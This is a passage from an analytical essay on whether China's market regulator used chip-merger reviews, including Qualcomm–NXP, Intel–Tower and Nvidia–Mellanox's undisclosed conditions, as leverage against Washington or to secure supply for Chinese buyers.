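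### The complaint about patents

Chinese companies did have such a concern, that Qualcomm's patent licensing would spread to payments and cars. In *Merger Control 2025*, Liu and Li (2025), lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, report that Chinese stakeholders consistently complained about this and considered the remedies offered in Europe insufficient for China.

NXP and Qualcomm licensed their patents differently. When a phone maker bought an NFC chip from NXP, the purchase included the right to use the patents in it. Qualcomm required buyers of its baseband chips to take a separate licence to its cellular patents. It also licensed only device makers, whereas NXP licensed other chipmakers too. If Qualcomm had applied its method to NXP's patents, phone makers could have had to pay once for the chip and again for the right to use it. The merged company would have held about a third of all NFC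 patents, and the Commission believed this would strengthen Qualcomm's position in lawsuits and so allow it to demand higher royalties.

Its remedies addressed this danger for NFC but did not cover patents for cars. Qualcomm's phone royalties were up to 5 percent of the price of the whole device. As MacroPolo's *From Windfalls to Pitfalls* (2018) illustrates, a maker would owe $20 on a $400 phone and $40 on an $800 phone, even if the more expensive phone used the same Qualcomm technology and had only a better screen and camera. Carmakers would understandably not want that system applied to them.

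China had fought Qualcomm over patents before. In 2015 the National Development and Reform Commission, which then handled this kind of antitrust case, fined the company $975 million after a 14-month investigation. Qualcomm also agreed to calculate its Chinese royalties on 65 percent of a phone's price, which lowered the effective rate for 4G phones to about 2.3 percent. The investigation covered Qualcomm's licensing of 3G and 4G patents and its sales of baseband chips (Dechert). This earlier case is the best evidence that Chinese objections to the merger were genuine, because the grievance predated the Trump administration and phone makers in other countries shared it.

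The 2015 case also shows that Chinese regulators could get better terms from Qualcomm when they wanted them. In 2018 they had a stronger position, because Qualcomm needed their approval for a $44 billion purchase. Either Qualcomm rejected their terms, or they never named terms that would have secured approval. Neither side has published the offers.

### Industrial policy without a message to Washington

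Officials may have wanted secure supplies and fair prices for Chinese chip buyers, and more room for Chinese chipmakers to grow. These aims go beyond competition in the narrow sense, but they need not involve bargaining with Washington. Liu and Li similarly write that the Qualcomm case may reflect SAMR's wish for domestic companies to get patents and other inputs on reasonable terms.

When SAMR reviews a chip merger, it usually consults the ministries for industry and for science, the National Development and Reform Commission and the China Semiconductor Industry Association, according to Xue and Gu, two lawyers at the firm Zhong Lun, in their 2021 article *China*. They found that the authority had raised the danger of bundling in every conditionally approved chip merger between companies that sold related products or supplied each other's markets. They infer that the concern comes from those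 consultations. Bundling is not automatically illegal in China, so extracting a promise during a merger review also saves the regulator from having to prove abuse later. China could ask an American acquirer for more than the US agency did simply because its officials listen to Chinese chip buyers.

MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, took this reasoning furthest. It wrote in November 2018 that China's blocking of the deal "was bound to happen, irrespective of the trade war". Years of paying Qualcomm for 3G patents had convinced Beijing that China needed its own technology and a role in setting standards. By 2018, Huawei and ZTE held about 10 percent of the critical patents for 5G, compared with Qualcomm's 15 percent. This history is persuasive, but if the deal was bound to fail regardless of the trade war, Xi's reported openness to it in December is hard to explain.

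Anyone who attributes the review to industrial policy must also explain why China let the deal lapse instead of approving it with conditions. Conditions could have required Qualcomm to supply Chinese customers and limit its royalties for years, while the lapse produced no commitments. The lapse kept NXP independent, with its own licensing practices, which was enough for the Chinese companies that had wanted the deal stopped. Officials who wanted better terms for chip buyers had more reason to keep negotiating, and SAMR said it hoped to do so.

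### What China could have feared from Intel and Tower

China gave no explanation to assess in the Tower case. Antitrust authorities in the United States and Europe had cleared the deal, according to Capacity Media's *China blamed for scuppering Intel's $5.4bn Tower deal*, and an ordinary competition problem is hard to find. Tower was only the world's ninth-largest foundry by capacity at the end of 2021 (Design & Reuse's *With Tower acquisition, Intel will take over industry's ninth largest foundry* (2022)), and it was not a close rival to Intel. Intel specialised in the most advanced chips. Tower, as TechSpot notes, used older processes, from 1,000 down to 65 nanometres, to make chips for carmakers and producers of specialised equipment.

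It is easier to make a case for concern about supply. The market research firm TrendForce thought the purchase suited Intel's aim of making the foundry industry less concentrated in Asia and would give Intel more freedom to decide which factory made which products. A Chinese company that had its chips made at Tower could have lost capacity to customers elsewhere. The export controls of 2022 would have made that worry more pressing.

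SAMR has never confirmed this reconstruction. Even if it is correct, the obvious remedy would have been a promise of continued supply, which may have been among the demands that the *Wall Street Journal* reported. If Intel refused, the disagreement was over conditions, and explaining it does not require a theory about Washington. If Intel agreed and still got no approval, supply cannot have been the whole reason.

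### The regulator's overall record

Monaghan, Ren and Wang (2025) defend SAMR more broadly in *China Merger Control*. The three, who are partners at firms that advise on competition cases, argue that people overstate the part politics plays in Chinese reviews. Between 2008 and the end of 2023 the authorities reviewed 5,781 mergers, approved 61 with conditions and prohibited three, so they intervened in about 1.1 percent of cases. The three also point to workload as a non-political reason for delay. SAMR has about 20 people for this work, and in 2023 it reviewed 797 cases, or about 40 per person. The European Commission has 117 people and reviewed fewer than half as many cases, or fewer than four per person.

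Most of the 797 were simple cases that need little work, but a staff shortage could still slow the complicated ones. It might have contributed to the delay over Tower. It is a poor explanation for the end of the Qualcomm review, because SAMR said it had finished evaluating Qualcomm's latest plan and rejected it.

The low rate of intervention is also weak evidence against the leverage view. Monaghan and colleagues reject the claim that political factors "always influence the process", and their figures support them, but the leverage view is only about a few strategic deals. Most filings are for joint ventures and purchases that don't interest any foreign government, so nobody would expect China to use them against Washington. If China had used just two of the 5,781 reviews as leverage, the overall rate would look the same.

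The count of prohibitions also leaves out lapsed deals such as Qualcomm's and Intel's. The three deals China formally blocked were Coca-Cola's purchase of the juice maker Huiyuan, an alliance of container shipping lines, and a merger of two Chinese game-streaming companies. Monaghan and colleagues acknowledge that some companies abandoned their deals when they expected an adverse decision.

An average over all industries also hides the higher rate of conditions on chip deals. Elizabeth Wang, one of the three authors, had earlier examined these deals with Huang and other economists in *A Reflection on China's Merger Reviews*. They found that China attached conditions to six of 72 semiconductor deals from 2016 to 2020, or 8.3 percent, compared with 1 percent of all mergers. The six do not include Qualcomm's bid for NXP, which fell within that period.

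## What other chip deals show about the two views

SAMR published no reasons in the Qualcomm and Intel cases, but the two views lead to different expectations about other chip mergers that passed its review or lapsed during it. If China uses approvals as leverage against Washington, approvals should tend to come when relations improve, and American buyers should fare worse than other buyers with similar deals. If SAMR decides based on competition and supply, diplomacy should make little difference, and its conditions should address those two concerns.

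### Do approvals follow diplomacy?

In May 2022 Broadcom, which had moved its headquarters from Singapore to the United States in 2018, agreed to buy VMware for about $61 billion. VMware's software lets one physical server do the work of several. SAMR paused the review period for about two months. President Biden met Xi near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, SAMR approved the deal with conditions on 21 November, and Broadcom completed it the next day.

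This sequence fits the leverage view, but either the summit or the merger agreement's end date could explain the timing. The two were only 11 days apart, and SAMR had to approve the deal by the end date, 26 November, or let it lapse.

Synopsys, an American maker of software for designing chips, agreed in January 2024 to buy the engineering software company Ansys for $35 billion. SAMR called the deal in for review that May and approved it in July 2025, within days of an easing of US–China tensions. Foster and Zhu (2025), in *China Is Clearing More Global Deals*, see a pattern in this and in SAMR's approval a few weeks earlier of the American grain trader Bunge's $8 billion purchase of Viterra, which also came within days of an easing of tensions. They write that meetings between ministers have tended to lead to approvals since the first Trump administration. Foster and Zhu know the process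 well as lawyers at Skadden, which advises companies on these reviews, but they do not count the approvals that came at other times.

In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department told Synopsys to stop selling chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction on 2 July, 12 days before SAMR's approval. One of SAMR's conditions was continued supply to Chinese customers, which Synopsys could hardly promise while the US government forbade the sales. An official who cared only about supply would therefore also have waited until the restriction was lifted.

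Several deals don't fit the pattern. SAMR approved Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli company Mellanox in April 2020, while Trump was blaming China for the pandemic. It approved the purchase of Xilinx by the American chipmaker AMD in January 2022, when there was little or no thaw in relations. Three members of Biden's cabinet visited Beijing between June and August 2023, but Intel's agreement with Tower still lapsed between the second visit and the third.

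Diplomacy probably affects the timing of some approvals. Skadden (2022) thought that sanctions or legislation might cause "temporary delays", a more modest claim than saying that Beijing trades approvals for concessions. The two governments meet so often that most approvals will fall near some meeting, so a fair test would list the important meetings first and then check every conditional approval and lapse against them. An internal record showing that a finished case waited for a summit would be stronger evidence, but SAMR doesn't release such records.

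### Were American buyers singled out?

Two more acquisitions by American companies failed between Qualcomm's and Intel's. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in 2019 to buy its Japanese competitor Kokusai Electric for $2.2 billion, and later raised the price to $3.5 billion. China had not approved the deal by its deadline of 19 March 2021, and Applied paid a $154 million termination fee. DuPont agreed in November 2021 to buy Rogers, an Arizona company whose materials are used in circuit boards and electric cars, for $5.2 billion. DuPont gave up a year later, also without Chinese approval, and paid a fee of $162.5 million.

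All four buyers were American. DuPont abandoned its deal on 1 November 2022, less than four weeks after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. But the companies had hoped to close by the middle of that year, so the deal was already late when the restrictions began.

The supply argument explains the Kokusai case well. Chinese chip factories bought its machines, and Washington had restricted exports to SMIC, China's largest foundry, in December 2020. Chinese officials therefore had reason to worry about a Japanese supplier passing into American ownership. They had less reason to worry about Rogers, which was already American. In that case, either SAMR had an ordinary competition concern about the merging companies' materials, or politics mattered more. SAMR published nothing that would show which explanation is right.

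The best comparison for Intel and Tower is MaxLinear's $3.8 billion bid for Silicon Motion, a Taiwanese company that designs controllers for flash memory. Like Intel, MaxLinear is American, and the two agreements were signed within three months of each other. SAMR approved MaxLinear's purchase, with conditions, on 26 July 2023, three weeks before Intel's agreement lapsed. US export controls had been in force for nine months by then, so SAMR was evidently not refusing every American chip company that summer. MaxLinear abandoned the purchase within hours of the approval, for its own reasons, and the two companies entered a legal dispute.

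This rules out a blanket policy of retaliation, but not a selective one. Intel was much more important to Washington's plans for American chip manufacturing than MaxLinear was, so a government looking for leverage would have chosen Intel. But the supply view can also explain the difference, because Tower owned factories whose capacity a new owner could redirect, while Silicon Motion only designed chips and had them made elsewhere.

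In *China SAMR’s Review Process in Cross-Border Technology M&A*, an undergraduate honours thesis at the University of Connecticut, Paknia (2026) tested statistically for bias. Paknia examined SAMR's legal powers, all its adverse outcomes since 2018, and the Synopsys case in detail. Technology and semiconductor deals appeared among the conditional approvals at 2.5 times the expected rate. The result is significant at the 1 percent level, meaning a gap this large would occur less than 1 percent of the time if technology deals were no more likely than others to receive conditions.

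The finding is believable and agrees with the higher rate of conditions on chip deals that Wang and colleagues found for 2016 to 2020. Skadden observed in 2022 that nearly all the prohibitions, conditional approvals and abandoned deals of the previous decade were in technology sectors important to China's growth. But the finding can't establish the reason for this pattern. A few large companies dominate many chip markets, and their products have to work together, so a regulator with no interest in politics would also attach conditions to chip mergers more often than to hotel mergers. Paknia concludes that competition analysis and political economy are hard to disentangle in these reviews.

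The 2.5 figure also compares technology with other industries, while the leverage view is about American companies. A better test would compare American and other buyers of chip companies with similar market shares, but there are few cases. SAMR approved the Taiwanese company GlobalWafers' purchase of Siltronic, a German maker of silicon wafers, with conditions in January 2022. That deal lapsed about ten days later because the German government had not approved it by the end date, so China isn't the only country where a chip merger can lapse without a decision.

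### What did China ask for?

In most conditional approvals of chip mergers, SAMR has asked the merged company for some combination of three promises: to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and under existing contracts, to keep its products compatible with those of other companies, and not to bundle its products. Synopsys made all three, promised not to discriminate on price or service, and agreed to the same divestitures that the American and European authorities had required.

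Regulators elsewhere also ask for promises about compatibility and bundling. The European Commission asked for compatibility commitments from Qualcomm in the NXP deal and from Broadcom in the VMware deal. Supply promises are more specific to China, and SAMR also seeks them outside the chip industry. China Briefing's *SAMR’s Extraterritorial M&A Review* reports supply commitments in SAMR's 2025 approvals of deals involving soybeans, lithium and copper. According to Skadden, SAMR is very willing to insist on conditions for China alone, even when every other authority has approved a deal unconditionally, and many Chinese companies are skilled at using the process to win commercial benefits.

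SAMR's conditions cover details such as technical compatibility, which would matter little if its main aim was to send messages to Washington. The conditions therefore favour the view that it wants reliable supplies for Chinese buyers, but most of them come from deals that SAMR was willing to approve. The offers that Qualcomm and Intel made, and SAMR's replies, would be much better evidence about the two lapsed deals, but none of the parties has published them.

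### Nvidia's promise about Mellanox

Nvidia designs the processors that most AI systems run on. In March 2019 it agreed to pay $6.9 billion for Mellanox, whose networking equipment links thousands of such processors so they can work on one task. Mellanox sold a lot of equipment in China. *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), by the law firm Akin Gump, describes a yearlong investigation, mostly into what might happen if one company sold both kinds of product. SAMR announced its approval on 16 April 2020, sooner than many had expected after Qualcomm's experience.

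SAMR attached seven conditions to the approval and withheld the text of two. The five it published cover bundling, supply, compatibility, open-source software and the protection of other companies' information, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026). Akin Gump's lawyers said at the time that this seemed to be the first published ruling the regulator had redacted, and suggested national security as a possible reason, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia’s China Deal Kept From U.S. Investors Raises National Security Questions* (2026).

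The subject of one withheld condition became public more than six years later. On 2 December 2026 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered questions under oath from the leaders of two committees of the US House of Representatives, which released the transcript five days later (House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026)). Teter said that Nvidia had made a concession about where Mellanox's technology would stay, because the Chinese regulators feared that Nvidia would "turn Mellanox technology into U.S. technology" and so cut off Chinese customers. Associated Press' *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026) quotes this passage.

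A later version of the story, which ABC News (2026) carried under the same title, describes the concession more narrowly, as an agreement to keep Mellanox's engineering operations and staff in Israel. Teter said Nvidia had planned to do so anyway. His statement about the regulators' fears was his own belief about a negotiation six years earlier. He also objected when his questioners called the clauses confidential, preferring to call them "non-public, not confidential from you all".

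On the day of the interview, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, had already called Nvidia's promise a "secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party" not to bring critical technology to the United States (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). This goes further than Teter's reported words. Nvidia made the promise to a market regulator as a condition of a merger, and the existence of two unpublished conditions had been public since 2020. Moolenaar was also campaigning for stricter export controls at the time. But he was right that American officials and investors did not know what Nvidia had promised. The exact wording is still unpublished, and the subject of the other withheld condition is unknown.

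The location of Mellanox's engineers matters because American export controls cover goods made in the United States and foreign goods that contain enough American technology or depend on it in certain ways. American ownership does not by itself bring a foreign company's products under the rules. Because Nvidia kept the engineering in Israel instead of moving it to California, it was harder, though not impossible, for Washington to restrict the resulting products.

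CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing* (2026) reports that the agreement helped Chinese state-controlled companies get around US export controls. It may have had that effect, since Chinese companies could link weaker processors through Mellanox equipment to build more powerful systems. But the broad controls on AI chips date from October 2022, so Nvidia and SAMR can't have written the 2020 condition in response to them. By 2020, Chinese officials had seen the American ban on ZTE and the restrictions on Huawei, and they may well have expected more such restrictions.

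The Mellanox condition is the best evidence on either side about what China wants from chip mergers. It shows that officials were worried about supply and saw American policy as the threat to it. SAMR used its power over an American company to protect Chinese buyers from future American decisions. Because the condition was secret, it was a poor way to pressure the US government, which could not respond to a demand it did not know about. Whether it counts as leverage depends partly on the definition, since SAMR was responding to US policy but not bargaining over it.

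It also suggests more specifically what SAMR might have wanted from Intel. Tower, like Mellanox, was an Israeli company with Chinese customers that an American company wanted to buy. An obvious request would have been a promise to keep Tower's technology and production outside the United States. That would have been awkward for Intel in 2023, when it was seeking large American subsidies to build factories at home. Nobody has reported that SAMR made this request, so it remains a guess.

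CFIUS makes comparable demands when it lets a foreign buyer take over an American business. It commonly limits the transfer of intellectual property and technical information abroad, requires certain operations to stay in the United States, or secures continued supply to the US government. These agreements are normally confidential too. Both governments want to influence where important technology goes, but CFIUS tries to keep it out of foreign hands, while SAMR tried to keep it available to Chinese companies, which still depended on foreign suppliers. CFIUS also imposes its terms on American businesses, whereas SAMR's condition governed what an American company could do with its engineers in Israel.

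China Money Network quotes Chris McGuire, a former technology official at the US National Security Council, as telling CBS that American companies "should not be cutting those deals" if the deals give China leverage over them. Without such a deal in 2020, Nvidia would probably have had to give up Mellanox, as Qualcomm had given up NXP.

### Did the leverage change US policy?

SAMR can also enforce its conditions of approval after a deal closes. On 9 December 2024, Chinese state media reported that SAMR was investigating whether Nvidia had broken its Mellanox commitments (Lim 2024). A week earlier, the United States had restricted exports to about 140 more Chinese companies and limited sales of advanced memory chips.

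SAMR announced its preliminary finding on 15 September 2025, while American and Chinese officials were in Madrid for trade talks. It found that Nvidia had failed to comply fully with the 2020 conditions (Fortune (2025)). Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) called the announcement a surprise that raised the pressure on Washington. The regulator could have published a preliminary finding in any week that year, so the timing is hard to explain as routine.

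Nvidia has said in its filings that the findings concern its compliance with US export controls (Stan, 2026, *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval*). Those controls force it to sell weaker chips in China than elsewhere, and it had promised SAMR to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and equal terms. If the findings concern nothing else, Nvidia broke its promise to SAMR by obeying US law. The possible fine would not have worried Nvidia much. Caixin Global (2025) notes that regulators based Qualcomm's 2015 fine on its sales in China. Nvidia's Chinese sales were $5.8 billion in its 2023 fiscal year, so on that basis the 10 percent maximum would have been $580 million, far less than the cost of losing access to Chinese customers.

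Qualcomm's purchase of Autotalks, a small Israeli company whose chips let cars exchange warnings, gave SAMR a second case. Qualcomm first tried to buy Autotalks in 2023 and gave up in 2024, partly because of antitrust problems in the United States. It completed the purchase in June 2025 for about a quarter of the original price, according to Foster and Zhu. In October SAMR announced an investigation, saying it had told Qualcomm in March 2024 to file the deal for review and that Qualcomm had gone ahead without doing so.

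That complaint has a legal basis and seems stronger than the one SAMR has against Nvidia. But the investigation became public on 10 October, the day after China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. SAMR could have had a good case and still have timed the investigation deliberately.

Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed on a truce. The White House said on 1 November that China would end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, including antitrust investigations. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of Chinese companies already subject to them.

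Here competition cases appear in a trade agreement alongside tariffs and export rules. This is stronger evidence than the White House's 2018 report of what Xi had said over dinner about Qualcomm and NXP, because ending the investigations was one of several commitments in a deal that both governments began to carry out. However, it is still the American account, and the cases were a small part of what China had to offer. China's controls on rare earths threatened factories across the United States, and they are a much more likely reason for Washington's concessions than a possible fine for Nvidia.

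China has not clearly ended the Nvidia case either. Stan reported in December 2026 that SAMR had yet to publish its final conclusions. Nvidia became eligible in April 2026 to ask for the removal of the Mellanox conditions, but they remain binding until SAMR formally lifts them. There appears to be no published outcome for Autotalks either. SAMR may have quietly dropped both investigations, or it may be keeping them for the next dispute. A final decision against Nvidia that gave reasons would show which products it failed to supply and whether American law was the only reason. If SAMR closed the case without explanation after finding a violation, that would suggest it had done so as part of a bargain.

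China gained even less from the lapsed mergers. Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2023, two months after Intel abandoned its purchase of Tower, and again in December 2024. The one clear American retreat during a merger review was Trump's rescue of ZTE in 2018, and there is no public evidence that he did it to help Qualcomm's purchase of NXP. Letting a deal lapse also ends whatever leverage it gave, because there is nothing left to approve. An investigation can stay open for years, which makes it more useful to a government that wants something to trade.
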